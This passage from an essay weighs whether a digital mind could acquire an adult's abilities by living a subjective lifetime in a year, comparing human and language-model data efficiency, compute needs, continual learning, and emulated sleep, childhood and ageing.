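Each copy would also live for only a month, so none could learn from its own experience how a decision turns out after five years, or what it is like to know someone from childhood. Cotra's horizons measure how much this matters. In one of her models, a share *q* of the training goes to skills with a horizon of one second, the same share of the rest goes to skills with a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to about thirty years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

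Short lives would suit the first case much better than the second. Cotra points out that many jobs consist largely of short episodes, such as a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a company. Short-term skills may also carry over to long-term tasks, or the learner might act only at the start of an episode while a simulation that needs little compute runs on to show the result. She was unsure which of these possibilities was right, and the success of parallel training in games with quick results does little to resolve the question.

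### Millions of words against trillions of tokens

People seem to learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Byrnes's critic estimates that a twelve-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while recent open models learned from 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 11 to 30 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. The essay describes the gap as four orders of magnitude, but these figures give more than five. At the same rate, a thirty-year-old would have heard about 250 million words. Even if a keen reader had encountered a billion, the models would have learned from at least 11,000 times as many.

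Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, says that reading a large model's training text would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes. That is about right for 30 trillion words and a person who reads two hours a day for eighty years. A digital mind reading nonstop at thirty times human speed would need nearly 8,000 years to read that text. A lifetime lived in a year would therefore supply only a tiny fraction of the text that language models learn from now.

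Byrnes's critic argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies and keys. Players' finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, evidently because much of their usual speed had come from prior knowledge.

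Children also learn from more than words. The critic estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age twelve, roughly fifteen times the information in a large text collection. Byrnes reasonably replies that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed. If the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence, they should be far behind.

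Another possible explanation is size. The critic sets the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses against the 10 trillion connections that rumours give to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy, according to a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

N is the number of connections, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The formula supports the argument only up to a point, because the last term stays the same however large N becomes. Size alone therefore cannot make up for a severe shortage of data. If brains follow anything like this formula, they must have much better constants.

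### Can better methods close the gap?

Researchers have found several ways to get more out of the same data. A language model that goes through its text four times learns almost as much as one that reads four times as much new text once. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on pairs of related ones, and used these as extra training text. This gave up to about 60 percent of the benefit of having twenty times as much original text. These gains are useful but small next to a factor of 11,000 or more.

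Programs that learn using their own predictions have come closer to human efficiency, at least in games. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human baseline on 15 of them. It scored more than seven times as high as people at *Asterix*, but scored 100 points at *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. *Private Eye* requires long exploration with few rewards, as does much of growing up.

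Byrnes doubts that imagined practice should count as sample efficiency. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important if only 100 of the games had been real and the rest imagined. The amounts of real and imagined experience both matter for fitting a lifetime into a year, because the world has to supply the real experience and the imagined experience adds to the computing.

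Byrnes and his critic disagree most clearly about what would happen if a program had a human upbringing. Suppose it spent the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then took thirty hours of driving lessons. Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could then drive like a person, because if one could, self-driving companies would have taken this much easier route. His critic agrees that some ideas are missing, but sees a 60 percent chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. He thinks the companies have struggled partly because their models have to fit on a car's computer.

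Byrnes's challenge seems to me the better test, because it gives the program as much time to learn as a person has. Nobody has reported passing it. The raw ratio of words to tokens exaggerates the gap because of the unfair comparisons, but correcting for them does not give us an algorithm that develops an adult's abilities.

They also disagree about how much computation training would take. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level mind from scratch. Such a chip performs a few times 10^14 FLOP/s, so a lifetime in the reference case would take it about a century. His guess therefore depends on the brain's work taking far less computation than Carlsmith estimated. The critic expects most gains in sample efficiency to require extra computation for each experience, and thinks training would take at least a thousand times what the best gaming GPU offers.

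### Learning that never stops

Adults can also keep learning, whereas Kanan describes a language model's knowledge as effectively frozen once training ends. The model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from an example in a conversation, but this does not change its connection strengths, so it loses that knowledge when the conversation ends. People build each skill on earlier ones, as infants learn to control their limbs before they walk or run. According to Kanan, today's models don't show this kind of cumulative learning and aren't well tested for it.

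Continuous training is not enough to give a digital mind an adult's abilities, because the same connections store many skills, and changing them to learn something new can damage something old. A mind that learned arithmetic in January and spent February on music might forget how to multiply. Training on everything at once avoids the problem, which is one reason language models learn from a thorough mixture of texts, but a mind that lives through thirty years meets its experiences in order.

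One remedy is replay, in which the program mixes old experiences with new ones. Byrnes's critic expects a full solution to combine replay with an internal model of the world and a way of moving recent memories into permanent connections. All three would take more computation per subjective second.

The reference case's arithmetic would use only a little over 2 percent of the Rubin GPUs' peak, so in principle the chips could replay dozens of old experiences alongside each new one. They would read each synapse's strength once and use it several times. Continual learning might therefore increase electricity use more than the amount of hardware needed. This approach works best when the replayed experiences share many synapses.

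### Sleep, childhood and old age

One biological doubt about a single fast mind is whether its sleep would still work. Sleeping brains replay recent experiences, which seems to help them keep memories. At thirty times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take 16 minutes. There is no obvious reason it would work less well if everything involved sped up together. But a copied brain might lack some slow chemical process that its designers considered unimportant, which would make its sleep useless at any speed.

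A young brain forms many more synapses than it keeps and goes on insulating its long fibres into adulthood. A brain emulation of a newborn would have to include these changes, while one copied from an adult could omit most of them. Children also learn some things, such as the sounds of a language, more easily at certain ages. The first seven years would pass in 85 days, so if the supply of speech failed for two weeks, the child would go more than a year without hearing people talk.

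A learner with a different design might not need sleep or a childhood in this sense, or even thirty years of experience. Byrnes points out that the smartest fifteen-year-olds are better programmers than most adults, even though they didn't spend every minute learning efficiently. Needing fifteen years instead of thirty would halve the speed-up factor.

Old age is a problem mainly for copies. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible as they gain subjective experience, even though their hardware stays new. He compares them to large software systems, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to more purposes. Similarly, artificial neural networks that learn a long series of tasks sometimes learn the later ones more slowly than a new network would. If Hanson is right, a mind running at thirty times human speed would age a year about every twelve days.

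He may be wrong about the cause. Some of the mental decline in old people comes from damaged blood vessels and dying cells, which an emulation could leave out. But if experience itself makes minds rigid, the only remedy might be to restore an earlier saved copy, losing everything learned since. A copied thirty-year-old would end the year at a subjective age of sixty, when many people still do excellent work. After an eighty-year run the copy would be 110, and nobody knows how well a mind that old could learn, even on perfect hardware.
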